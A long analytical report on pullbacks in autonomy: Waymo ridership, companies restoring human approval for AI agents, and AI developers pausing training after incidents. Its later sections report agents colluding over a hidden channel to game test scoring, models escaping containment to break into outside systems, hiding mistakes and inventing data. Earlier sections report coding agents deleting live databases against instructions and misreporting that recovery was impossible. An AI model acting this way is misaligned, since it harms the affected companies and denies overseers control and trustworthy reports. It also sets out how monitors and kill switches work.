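California has better data and a longer series. The Driverless Digest's *What CPUC Data Reveals About Waymo’s Deadheading and Utilization* found that trips there had roughly tripled in a year and grown 26-fold in two, with data up to September 2025. Hubbard's figure for September 2026 is 50% above the year before. Working backwards from these gives approximate figures for each September:

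| Period | Area | Weekly rides | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2023 – Sept 2024 | California | 9,000 to 79,000 | 4 months |
| Sept 2024 – Sept 2025 | California | 79,000 to 238,000 | 8 months |
| Sept 2025 – Sept 2026 | California | 238,000 to 357,000 | 21 months |
| May 2024 – April 2025 | All cities | 50,000 to 250,000 | 5 months |
| April 2025 – March 2026 | All cities | 250,000 to 500,000 | 11 months |
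| March – Sept 2026 | All cities | 500,000 to about 600,000 | 23 months |

Much of the slowdown happened before the freeway halt. In California, the doubling time had lengthened from four months to eight before Waymo offered any freeway rides. *Waymo's Bumpy Month* (2026) cites an analysis in which the monthly gain in California's weekly rides fell from 14,800 in January 2026 to 2,700 in March, two months before the halt.

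Ridership fell during the halt. Hubbard puts weekly rides in California at a peak of 330,400 in April, 315,000 in June and about 288,000 in July and August. That is roughly 240,000 fewer rides over the two months than at June's level. In September, with freeway service restored, rides rose 24% to a record. The average paid trip also became longer, but freeways had returned only partway through the quarter, so larger service areas and airport trips may have contributed.

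Whether the dip had a lasting effect depends on the growth rate assumed without it. If weekly rides had kept growing by 2,700 a month after April, as in March, they would have reached about 344,000 in September, less than the actual figure. If they had grown by 14,800 a month, as in January, they would have reached 404,000, and the actual figure would be 12% below that. The halt looks like a pause under the first assumption, and it looks like a retreat under the second only because a slowdown that began before the halt is attributed to it.

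Vehicle supply fits the longer trend better. Waymo had about 1,500 cars in spring 2025 and roughly 3,000 a year later, and each car gave about 24 rides a day on both dates. In California in September 2026 the figure was still about 24. Rides would grow about as fast as the fleet if Waymo were short of cars, but also if it bought cars only as demand grew, so the ratio alone can't show whether supply limited growth.

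Hubbard's data suggest that a shortage of cars did not limit Waymo's rides in the summer of 2026. The fleet kept growing while rides fell, and miles driven with no ride assigned rose by 50% in one quarter. Nearly 48% of the miles Waymo drove in California carried no passenger, up from 41%, which adds to its costs. Hubbard suggests that the fleet had outgrown demand, that cars were preparing for new areas, or that the freeway halt had left them poorly distributed.

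Waymo's expansion to new cities explains part of California's slowdown. By Herger's list, Waymo had at least 500 cars in Miami, Nashville, Dallas, Orlando and Houston. At California's rate, 500 cars would provide about 85,000 rides a week, more than the 47,000 by which September fell short of January's pace. This assumes that California had enough passengers for them, which the empty miles make doubtful. Still, sending cars to cities where the service is new and covers a small area would slow ride growth for a while, even if no car had driven into a construction zone.

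The incidents therefore explain a dip of a few months better than they explain the trend. The November order could have a larger effect if it lasts. Rides fell by about 13% from April to July and August. Losing freeways probably accounts for no more than that, because demand may also have been weak that summer. If rides grow by 50% a year, a permanent loss of that size would delay later milestones in California by about four months.

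Ride counts also don't measure how much help the cars need. Waymo's remote staff assisted its cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the second quarter. By that measure, the freeway halt didn't change how autonomous the cars were on the roads still open to them.

### The 2018 forecast and public fear

After Herzberg's death, many commentators predicted that crashes would set the whole industry back. The researchers Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan had warned in 2017 that people might overreact to the first accidents, slowing the adoption of safer cars.

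Companies fell behind their promised schedules. GM, for example, missed its 2019 target for launching driverless taxis. Firms that had no serious crash also missed their dates, mainly because the technology was harder than they had expected. Companies drove about half a million test miles in California in the year to November 2017 and about two million the following year, when Herzberg died. In December 2018 Waymo began selling rides, at first with staff in the cars, in a group of Phoenix suburbs that included Tempe.

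The forecast was more accurate on public opinion. AAA, the motoring association, has regularly asked US drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car.

| Survey | Afraid |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018, a month after Herzberg's death | 73% |
| January 2019 | 71% |
| Early 2021 | 54% |
| Early 2022 | 55% |
| Early 2023 | 68% |
| Early 2024, three months after Cruise's suspension | 66% |
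| Early 2025 | 61% |

Fear rose by ten points after Herzberg's death but by 2021 had fallen below its level before she died. It rose even more between 2022 and 2023, before a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian, and didn't rise after Cruise lost its permits. Tesla crashes and general unease about AI may have contributed to the 2023 increase, since survey respondents don't necessarily distinguish a driverless taxi from a private car with a supervised driving system.

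Fear also did not predict ridership well. In AAA's surveys from early 2023 to early 2025, about two thirds of drivers said they were afraid of self-driving cars, while Waymo's weekly paid rides grew more than tenfold. Most of the people surveyed lived in places with no driverless taxis, and a service with a few thousand cars needs only a small minority of people to be willing to ride.

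## Company AI agents and the return of human approval

California's DMV can order a driverless taxi off the freeway, but no agency issues permits for the AI agents that companies use to write code, answer customers or run computer systems. Each company decides what its own agents may do, and an administrator can change those permissions in minutes on a settings page. Companies can therefore easily reduce an agent's autonomy and later restore it, and outsiders rarely see either change.

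### The settings that fix an agent's autonomy

When a developer asks a coding agent to fix a fault on a company's website, the agent has to read the code, edit a file, test the edit and put the new version into *production*, the live system that customers use. How many of these steps it takes alone depends on its credentials, which actions need approval, and whether the user has switched on automatic approval. The damage from a mistake depends on whether anyone can undo it.

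An AI agent's credentials limit what it can do. A cloud service gives its customers access tokens, strings of characters that work like keys, and carries out any command that a valid token permits, whether a person or a program sent it. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists the kinds of token that the cloud company Railway offers. The broadest gives access to everything in a customer's account. Narrower ones give access to a single workspace or project, and a customer can limit a project token to one environment, such as a test copy of the site.

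Within that limit, approval rules set when the agent must stop and ask. Typically, it can read files freely but must wait for approval before changing one or running a command. A company can also require a single approval at the end. On Railway's website, changes collect in a batch and take effect only after somebody reviews and deploys them, so one human decision can cover dozens of steps.

Automatic approval lets an agent take some or all kinds of action without asking the user for permission. Claude Code users turn it on more often as they gain experience.

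Narrower credentials limit what an agent can do, and an approval rule shortens the time it can run alone, so both are pullbacks from autonomy. Adding a way to undo an agent's actions leaves its autonomy unchanged. If a service keeps deleted data for two days before destroying it, the agent can do exactly as much as before, but a mistake does less damage. Such a change may well prevent more damage than an approval rule that tired users click through.

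### Replit, Amazon and PocketOS

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software start-ups, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it to stop making changes. It then reported that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin got it back. His instruction in the chat was the only safeguard, because the agent's credentials let it delete everything and no rule required it to ask first.

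Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate each app's development database from its live one, make backups easier to restore, and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change the code. The separation was a real pullback, because by default the agent could no longer reach live data while it worked. But in September 2025, about two months after the deletion, Replit launched a version that it said could work unsupervised for up to 200 minutes, ten times as long as the previous version.

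Amazon's case is harder to interpret because the company disputes most of what journalists reported. In December 2025, part of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, failed. The Financial Times reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and Kiro deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that the outage affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs in one of its 39 regions. It blamed a misconfigured role, which it said could have caused the same damage if engineers had used a different tool or none at all. Amazon still made peer review mandatory for production access. This is a form of human approval, but it applies to access in general, not only to agents.

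In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) covers both the press reports and the company's denials. An internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but somebody removed the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, wrote that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the store. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, in the Financial Times, also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior colleague to sign off AI-assisted changes.

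Amazon denied reports that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI, when an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. The reports and the denial could both be partly right if Amazon tightened its checks on all changes to critical systems, whether or not AI was used. Outsiders can't settle this, so the senior-engineer reviews are weak evidence that large companies restore human approval after a failure. The peer review at AWS is better evidence because Amazon announced it itself.

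The failure at PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car-rental companies, is much better documented. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page dates it to 24 April 2026. A Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a test copy of the system when it deleted the live database.

According to Abdelwahab, the agent found an access token on the developer's computer and used it to send Railway, which hosted the data, a command to delete a storage volume. The token gave the broadest level of access. Railway's website would have delayed the deletion for 48 hours, but its API, the interface through which programs send commands, carried it out at once. The command also made the backups appear to be gone. Because Railway's own safeguards were on its website, which the agent didn't use, any approval rule in the coding tool would have had to catch this one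 call.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane objected that a single call had deleted the data without any confirmation step. At first, the newest backup PocketOS could use was three months old. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Railway soon recovered the rest of the data, apparently in full.

Railway then added the 48-hour delay to its API and said it would make the narrower tokens easier to choose. It did not start requiring human approval for deletions sent through the API. It also steers agents towards a newer connection, where tokens expire quickly and the customer picks the projects an agent can reach. The response resembles what stock exchanges did after 2010, when they added automatic protection and left the trading programs running. Railway had a commercial reason to respond this way, since many of its new customers arrive through agents.

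People who bear the loss themselves can be stricter. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a database while using Claude Code to update a website. Afterwards, he stopped letting agents run commands on his infrastructure and went back to checking every plan and running anything destructive himself. That is a full return to human approval for one kind of work. His case is known only because he wrote about it, and there may be thousands like it.

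### What companies report in surveys

VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed companies with at least 100 employees several times in 2026, and its figures come closest to a before-and-after measurement. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August, 56% of firms deploying autonomous agents either let them make some production changes based on automated tests, without human review, or were building towards that within a year. That was down from 75% in July. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

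A June survey, which VentureBeat also published, appears to have counted all firms, including those without agents. The August report gives results both for all firms and for only those with agents, so its figures can be compared with those from June or July, but the June and July figures cannot be compared with each other.

| | June, all firms | August, all firms | July, firms with agents | August, firms with agents |
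|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already allow some unreviewed changes | 34% | 27% | – | 32% |
| Building towards it | 33% | 20% | – | 24% |
| Either | 66% | 47% | 75% | 56% |
| Expect to keep human approval | – | 35% | 20% | 42% |

If the August figures are right, companies changed their minds very quickly, but there are good reasons to doubt them. VentureBeat drew each sample separately from its readers and panel members, who chose whether to answer. August had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at firms with agents. Even with a random sample of 118, the 56% would have a margin of error of about nine points, and nobody can calculate the extra error from people choosing whether to take part.

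In the same surveys, the share of respondents using OpenAI's tools for testing agents rose from 31% in July to 59% in August. Companies don't usually adopt software that fast. It seems more likely that the August respondents came from somewhat different firms, which could also explain some of the shift towards human approval.

One known difference between the samples is that more of the August respondents had the final say on buying AI (53%, up from 44% in July). This doesn't explain the fall. In July these people were more willing than average to do without review, so having more of them should have raised the August figure slightly. Among them, the share willing to do without review fell from 88% to 61%.

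The comparison with June suggests that firms mostly changed their plans. The share already allowing unreviewed changes was seven points lower in August than in June, while the share building towards them was 13 points lower. Plans for the next 12 months are easy to drop and just as easy to resume. Spending expectations barely changed. Human review was the most common answer when VentureBeat asked which area of reliability spending would grow most, but 30% chose it in August, compared with 31% in July.

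The reason the answers changed is also unknown. Plumb points out that the August survey came before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower AI development. One possible cause is that OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, but the published results don't link the break-in to the change.

VentureBeat's July report, *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, found that firms whose agents had passed their tests and then failed in front of customers were the most likely to remove people from the process. This fits badly with the idea that failures drive companies back to human approval. It doesn't necessarily mean that failure makes managers bolder, because firms that give agents more freedom will have more failures, and the survey measured both at the same time. But the failures hadn't been enough to make those firms more cautious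 than the others.

VentureBeat doesn't appear to have repeated the question since August. Other surveys from the second half of 2026 asked different ones, and the answers vary so much with the wording that they can't be strung together into a trend:

- Millares (2026), in *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds*, reports that 59.5% of firms already ran agents autonomously in production, and that 98% of leaders would let agents make production changes given the right safeguards. Caylent sells cloud services.
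- Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026) gives 90% planning to pursue autonomous IT and 77% requiring human approval. Riverbed sells software for monitoring networks.
- Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, covers 3,600 decision-makers, over half of whom said their AI could act on its own.

Caylent's 59.5% and VentureBeat's 32% were published within two months of each other and seem to measure nearly the same thing. They differ by more than the fall VentureBeat measured between July and August.

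In December, the consultancy EY published the most recent results, from a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* reports that 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, while 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery in place for most or all of their agents. EY also announced that 99% had had at least one problem or near miss with an agent in the past year that needed someone to step in. If that is even roughly true, ordinary agent failures can't explain why some firms are more cautious than others, because nearly all of them have had one. EY sells advice on controlling AI, so it has an interest in a high number, and a "near miss" can be very small.

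The figure that most strongly suggests a retreat comes from Sinch, which sells messaging and calling services to businesses and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Sinch reported that 74% of the companies it surveyed had withdrawn a customer-facing agent. Even if accurate, the figure would include a company that switched off one of its 20 agents for a weekend. It also doesn't show how many agents were restored or how soon, so it can't distinguish brief pauses from lasting retreats.

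Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 technology workers in 177 countries. In *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, Salivio (2026) reports that their use of agents at work had risen sharply over the year to June 2026, but most of their organisations still limited what agents could do alone, and 82% of respondents worried about accuracy and security.

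### What people let agents do

Survey answers describe policy, which can be stricter or looser than practice. The best evidence on practice is a study Anthropic published in February 2026. The company could follow whole Claude Code sessions, which let it time the uninterrupted runs. For customers who build their own agents on its models, it could see only single actions, so it took a random sample of 998,481 of them and had Claude judge how risky each was and whether a person seemed to be involved.

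The longest Claude Code runs nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, after the Replit deletion and through the month of the AWS outage. Anthropic's own staff also went from stepping in 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 times in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Incidents may still have an effect that these figures miss. The longest runs are about one in a thousand, and they belong to enthusiasts, who are the least likely to be put off by someone else's lost database. Automatic approval rises with experience, but users who reach 750 sessions are the ones who kept using the tool. Someone who gave up after an agent destroyed a project in the thirtieth session would not be among them, so a chart of autonomy against experience would leave out that retreat.

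Supervision was already common before 2026's failures. In the sample of single actions, about 80% came from agents with some kind of safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval rule, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic regards the second figure as an upper bound, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic thinks this is probably because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps. If so, approval rules are weakest on the long, complicated jobs where mistakes are hardest to spot.

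Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible. Requiring approval for those alone would stop an agent about eight times in every thousand actions, which most users could accept. But those actions are hard to identify. The PocketOS deletion was irreversible through Railway's API but would have been reversible on its website, and an agent, or a model grading the agent's actions afterwards, could easily miss the difference.

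Anthropic argues against requiring approval for every action, because it would slow people down without necessarily making anything safer. It thinks a person should instead be able to see what the agent is doing and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in this advice. The PocketOS case is evidence both for and against its view. A person watching the screen would have had no time to step in after the call went out, but a well-placed confirmation would have stopped it, and so would a token with narrower permissions.

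A later Anthropic report covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, a period that includes Grigorev's loss and both of Amazon's disputed outages. It found that users averaged 20 hours a week, and that the share of projects on GitHub, the main code-sharing site, with signs of a coding agent had more than doubled since late 2025. But these figures measure how much people used agents, not whether they became more careful about production systems.

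The data end before the month in which VentureBeat's figures fell, and no AI company seems to have published comparable data for the period since July 2026. The reported drop in willingness therefore can't yet be checked against measured behaviour. Until then, the August survey is best read as a hint that companies were postponing plans to remove reviewers.

### The ChatGPT bans of 2023

Companies have already been through one such cycle, long enough ago to see how it ended. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within months many large employers had blocked it at work. In the best-known case, Samsung's chip division allowed staff to use ChatGPT in March 2023, and within about three weeks engineers had pasted in confidential source code and the contents of an internal meeting. At the start of May the company banned such tools on its devices and networks, and asked staff not to enter company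 information into them on personal devices. It described the ban as temporary, until it could offer a secure alternative.

In November 2023 Samsung presented Gauss, its own AI model, which its employees were the first to use. By the end of 2025 its affiliate Samsung SDS had agreed to sell the business version of ChatGPT to other Korean companies. The group plainly no longer treated the product as unfit for offices, though the agreement doesn't show what Samsung's own engineers may use.

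Banks restricted AI tools earlier, and mostly without an incident. JPMorgan restricted ChatGPT in February 2023, reportedly as part of its normal controls on outside software, and Goldman Sachs and several others did the same that month. In the summer of 2024 JPMorgan introduced LLM Suite, an internal portal to models from outside companies. It had reached about 60,000 employees by August and about 200,000 some months later. Goldman gave its own assistant to the whole firm in June 2025 and said the following month that it was testing Devin, an autonomous coding agent.

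JPMorgan launched its portal about 18 months after its ban. That gap overstates the delay, because the bank had no obvious product to switch to for the first six months, until OpenAI began selling a version of ChatGPT with data protection for businesses in August 2023. Once the bank's rollout began, it was very fast, which is the catch-up we would expect from a deployment overhang.

After the bans, staff got AI inside systems that their employer controlled, with limits on where the data went. They were generally still not allowed to paste confidential material into a public chatbot. The bans therefore only paused the use of AI, but this one narrow restriction outlasted them. Replit similarly kept its agent away from live databases while letting it run for longer.

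The parallel with agents is imperfect because chatbots in 2023 answered questions and took no actions. Employers were therefore restricting use more than autonomy, and they feared leaks that a contract and a private server could largely prevent. An agent that misunderstands its task can do damage even inside a private system. The 2023 cycle is decent evidence that large companies lift a ban once a supplier fixes the problem behind it, but much weaker evidence of how long they will keep a reviewer in place when the problem is the model's judgement.

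### Pullbacks over cost and quality

Some of the most visible restraint in 2026 had nothing to do with accidents. In October Amazon revised its guidance for software engineers, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, explains that it now tells them to recognise when AI doesn't help. "Tokenmaxxing" means running up AI use for its own sake, and is named after tokens, the chunks of text by which providers measure and charge for use. Kobie (2026), in *Our most prolific engineers*, links the change to surging consumption and reports that Amazon was joining a growing list of companies with the same message.

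The guidance took no permissions away from any agent, so an engineer who thinks an agent is right for the job can let it do as much as before. It will probably lead to fewer pointless runs, which would lower token or session counts without changing how far anyone trusts the agent. Amazon was hardly retreating from AI at the time. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that an AWS team had just taken a new AI model from concept to public release in less than a week.

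Poor service can also lead a company to bring people back. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service staff. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that cost-cutting had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began hiring again so that customers could always reach a person. The assistant's work still grew, to the equivalent of about 850 staff by late 2025 according to Klarna, although headlines had presented the hiring as the company giving up on AI.

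An outsider would have trouble telling these causes apart in Amazon's AI use over 2026. The company had an outage in December, disputed new checks in March and a drive against waste in October, and a dip in any measure of use could come from any of them. Their consequences would differ, though. A spending limit loosens when prices fall or the tools improve, while an approval rule for production changes stays until somebody decides to remove it, and that person takes the blame for the next failure. Even a small approval rule therefore has a fair chance of lasting, and surveys and usage figures measure these rules worse than any other part of the pullbacks.

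## AI developers' own pauses in 2026

Some companies that buy AI agents may have grown more cautious in the summer of 2026, and they can restrict agents on a settings page. Developers had a bigger problem, because their models were misbehaving in training and testing, before any customer had used them. OpenAI stopped parts of its research twice between July and October, and it now trains its strongest models under much stricter rules. Over the same months, OpenAI and its rivals sold agents that could do more on their own than earlier ones.

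### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with their safeguards reduced so that the test would show their full ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI called the break-in a warning shot. Although it happened during a test, it counts as an incident because the models broke into a real company.

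Two employees of METR and one researcher from Redwood Research, organisations that study the risks of AI, spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices to investigate the incident, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Redwood researcher, Greenblatt (2026), summarised the findings in a post with the same title. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unapproved message board and cooperated for days to make the test's scoring system accept answers they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI chose which dates counted as part of the incident, so the investigation is better evidence of what the agents did that week than of how often such behaviour occurred.

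On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents, in which models hid mistakes, invented data, looked for leaked access keys and uploaded files to public websites (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The earliest was from October 2025, nine months before the break-in. OpenAI promised to publish future cases within six business days, or 12 if they needed a minor investigation, with more time for complicated ones.

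Many security experts said basic controls would have prevented many of the incidents, but Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, blamed both weak controls and models that had improved faster than the company expected. If the experts are right, OpenAI could add those controls and carry on much as before, as Replit did after its agent deleted a customer's database. If the models' own behaviour is a large part of the problem, the restrictions would need to last until someone finds a way to change that behaviour.

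### The first pause, July and August

Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped its strongest models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon introduced a more limited and secure way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. *Reinforcement learning* trains a model by rewarding it for good results, often while it uses tools, so a model can do real damage during training. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and a significant number of other workloads were waiting to move to safer environments. Neither of these delays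 had a clear end.

OpenAI had another reason to slow down besides the break-in. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, its next model. Under OpenAI's rules, a critical model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the break-in. The company's safety policy required stronger safeguards for such a model, so it would probably have slowed some of this work even if nothing had gone wrong in July.

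The August statement also required OpenAI to monitor all reinforcement learning and all tool-using evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. If the monitoring system flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm; otherwise they were expected to pause the activity. In September the company added a behavioural test that Astra had to pass before more employees could use it, according to Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026).

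### The second pause, September

On 20 September a research model working on an information-search task again got outside its closed environment and reached a public chatbot. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI judged this incident less serious than the earlier ones.

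The response was still broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and running them with tools, until 1 October. ChatGPT and the service that lets other companies build on OpenAI's models kept running. A smaller failure may have led to a bigger stop because the model had escaped after two months of work on containment, which cast doubt on the new controls, and because OpenAI was under political pressure. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked.

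According to OpenAI's later account, the pause began on 20 September, so the public knew about it for only about half of its 11 days. A company can evidently stop its most important research for several days without outsiders noticing, so there may have been other pauses that were never made public.

The delay for the model involved was probably longer than 11 days. OpenAI said it would not restart the interrupted training run and would begin a new one with more measures to keep the model within its task, so it also lost whatever it could not reuse from the old run.

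OpenAI also delayed a product, holding back GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Less than ten weeks later, GPT-6.2 Astra was publicly available.

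OpenAI had said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition nobody outside the company could check. By contrast, Waymo can return to California's freeways only when it satisfies the DMV. OpenAI also said it expected to pause again as new problems appeared.

### The rules since October

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the current rules, under which the company trains its strongest models without live internet access. 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), a Chinese summary, reports that OpenAI runs the models in closed environments on separate virtual machines and has cut the training clusters off from the outside network. The company argues that this is the most responsible way to train such models until alignment, monitoring and the security of the internet improve.

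OpenAI doesn't claim that the barriers are secure, and it uses its own strongest models to attack them. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October, reports that these models escaped hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet, and found ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated.

A central system called the Control Room can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch failed in September. That failure may be why the new system acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, instead of relying on each research project to build its own off switch. If the Control Room breaks down, frontier models stop producing output. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the real internet, the job pauses automatically.

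In August, people had up to half an hour to decide whether an alarm was real. For the most dangerous kind of alarm, a machine now stops the job before people decide. Stock exchanges made a similar change after their crashes.

The November rules also divide a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, with a review before each move to the next stage. They include *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risks are acceptable, and which the aviation and nuclear industries have long used. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had described them as an aspiration and acknowledged that AI developers would struggle to match the rigour of those industries, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. It is unclear from the first few safety cases whether they will become a real obstacle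 to further training or a routine document.

### Anthropic's incidents and Amodei's essay

Anthropic had similar failures. In July and August it reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and, according to 北京商报, found three cases in which Claude models had left a test environment run by an outside partner, which had set up the isolation incorrectly. The models reached real servers, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python code. Two affected companies learned of the intrusions only when Anthropic told them.

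Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work. It also froze the configuration of some reinforcement learning environments and paused training that it considered non-essential. The report gives no end date for these measures. Reassigning the engineers could slow Anthropic more than a short stop would, but only if they stay in their new roles.

In mid-September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a general slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He was proposing a slope loss, with slower progress that would "still seem fast".

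His plan had three steps. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's. Democratic governments and the industry would jointly govern the pace of development. The United States would seek an agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. Anthropic committed itself to the first step, whatever its rivals did. Evaluators can find problems and warn people, but the commitment didn't require Anthropic to slow the training of its models.

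*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf objected that the industry should not regulate itself, and that Anthropic was winning the race while preparing to go public. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that the US would not be "putting on brakes" while it led China.

Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that a White House accord had recommended similar steps across the industry. He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and slower development at the frontier. He still rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might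 then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

### What kept growing

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei's first essay. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), reported that the model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, compared with about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The index measures how often an AI agent completes a paid freelance project at least as well as a professional. By early December, the strongest public models were Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The call to slow frontier AI development had not yet produced a visible gap between releases.

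Consumer agents also spread quickly. In September, the month of its second pause, OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots for its more expensive subscriptions. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through any accounts the user connects. On 2 December OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). On 21 October Mark Zuckerberg said more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

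In October the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, called for companies to withdraw agents connected to the internet. The leading companies have taken a different position. OpenAI keeps models in training off the internet, partly because they may not have finished their safety training, but it distinguishes training from customers' use of its products. That distinction is reasonable for the July break-in, since OpenAI had deliberately weakened the safeguards on the models involved. It is less reassuring for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI was preparing for release when it found that the model's persistence was a problem.

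An agent that acts for a consumer can reach that person's email and bank card, which a model in a closed training environment cannot. OpenAI restricted its research models and expanded Dots in the same autumn, so its models lost autonomy in the laboratory but gained it in people's homes. The expansion changed their autonomy more than the training pauses did.

### Lawsuits, bills and unreleased models

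Some responses could outlast the pauses. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). The case might take years, and until it ends OpenAI has a strong reason not to weaken its new rules, because the state could use any loosening as evidence against it.

Members of Congress have made three major proposals, none of which was law by 4 December. The policy publication Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

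- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models do to others without being told to. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

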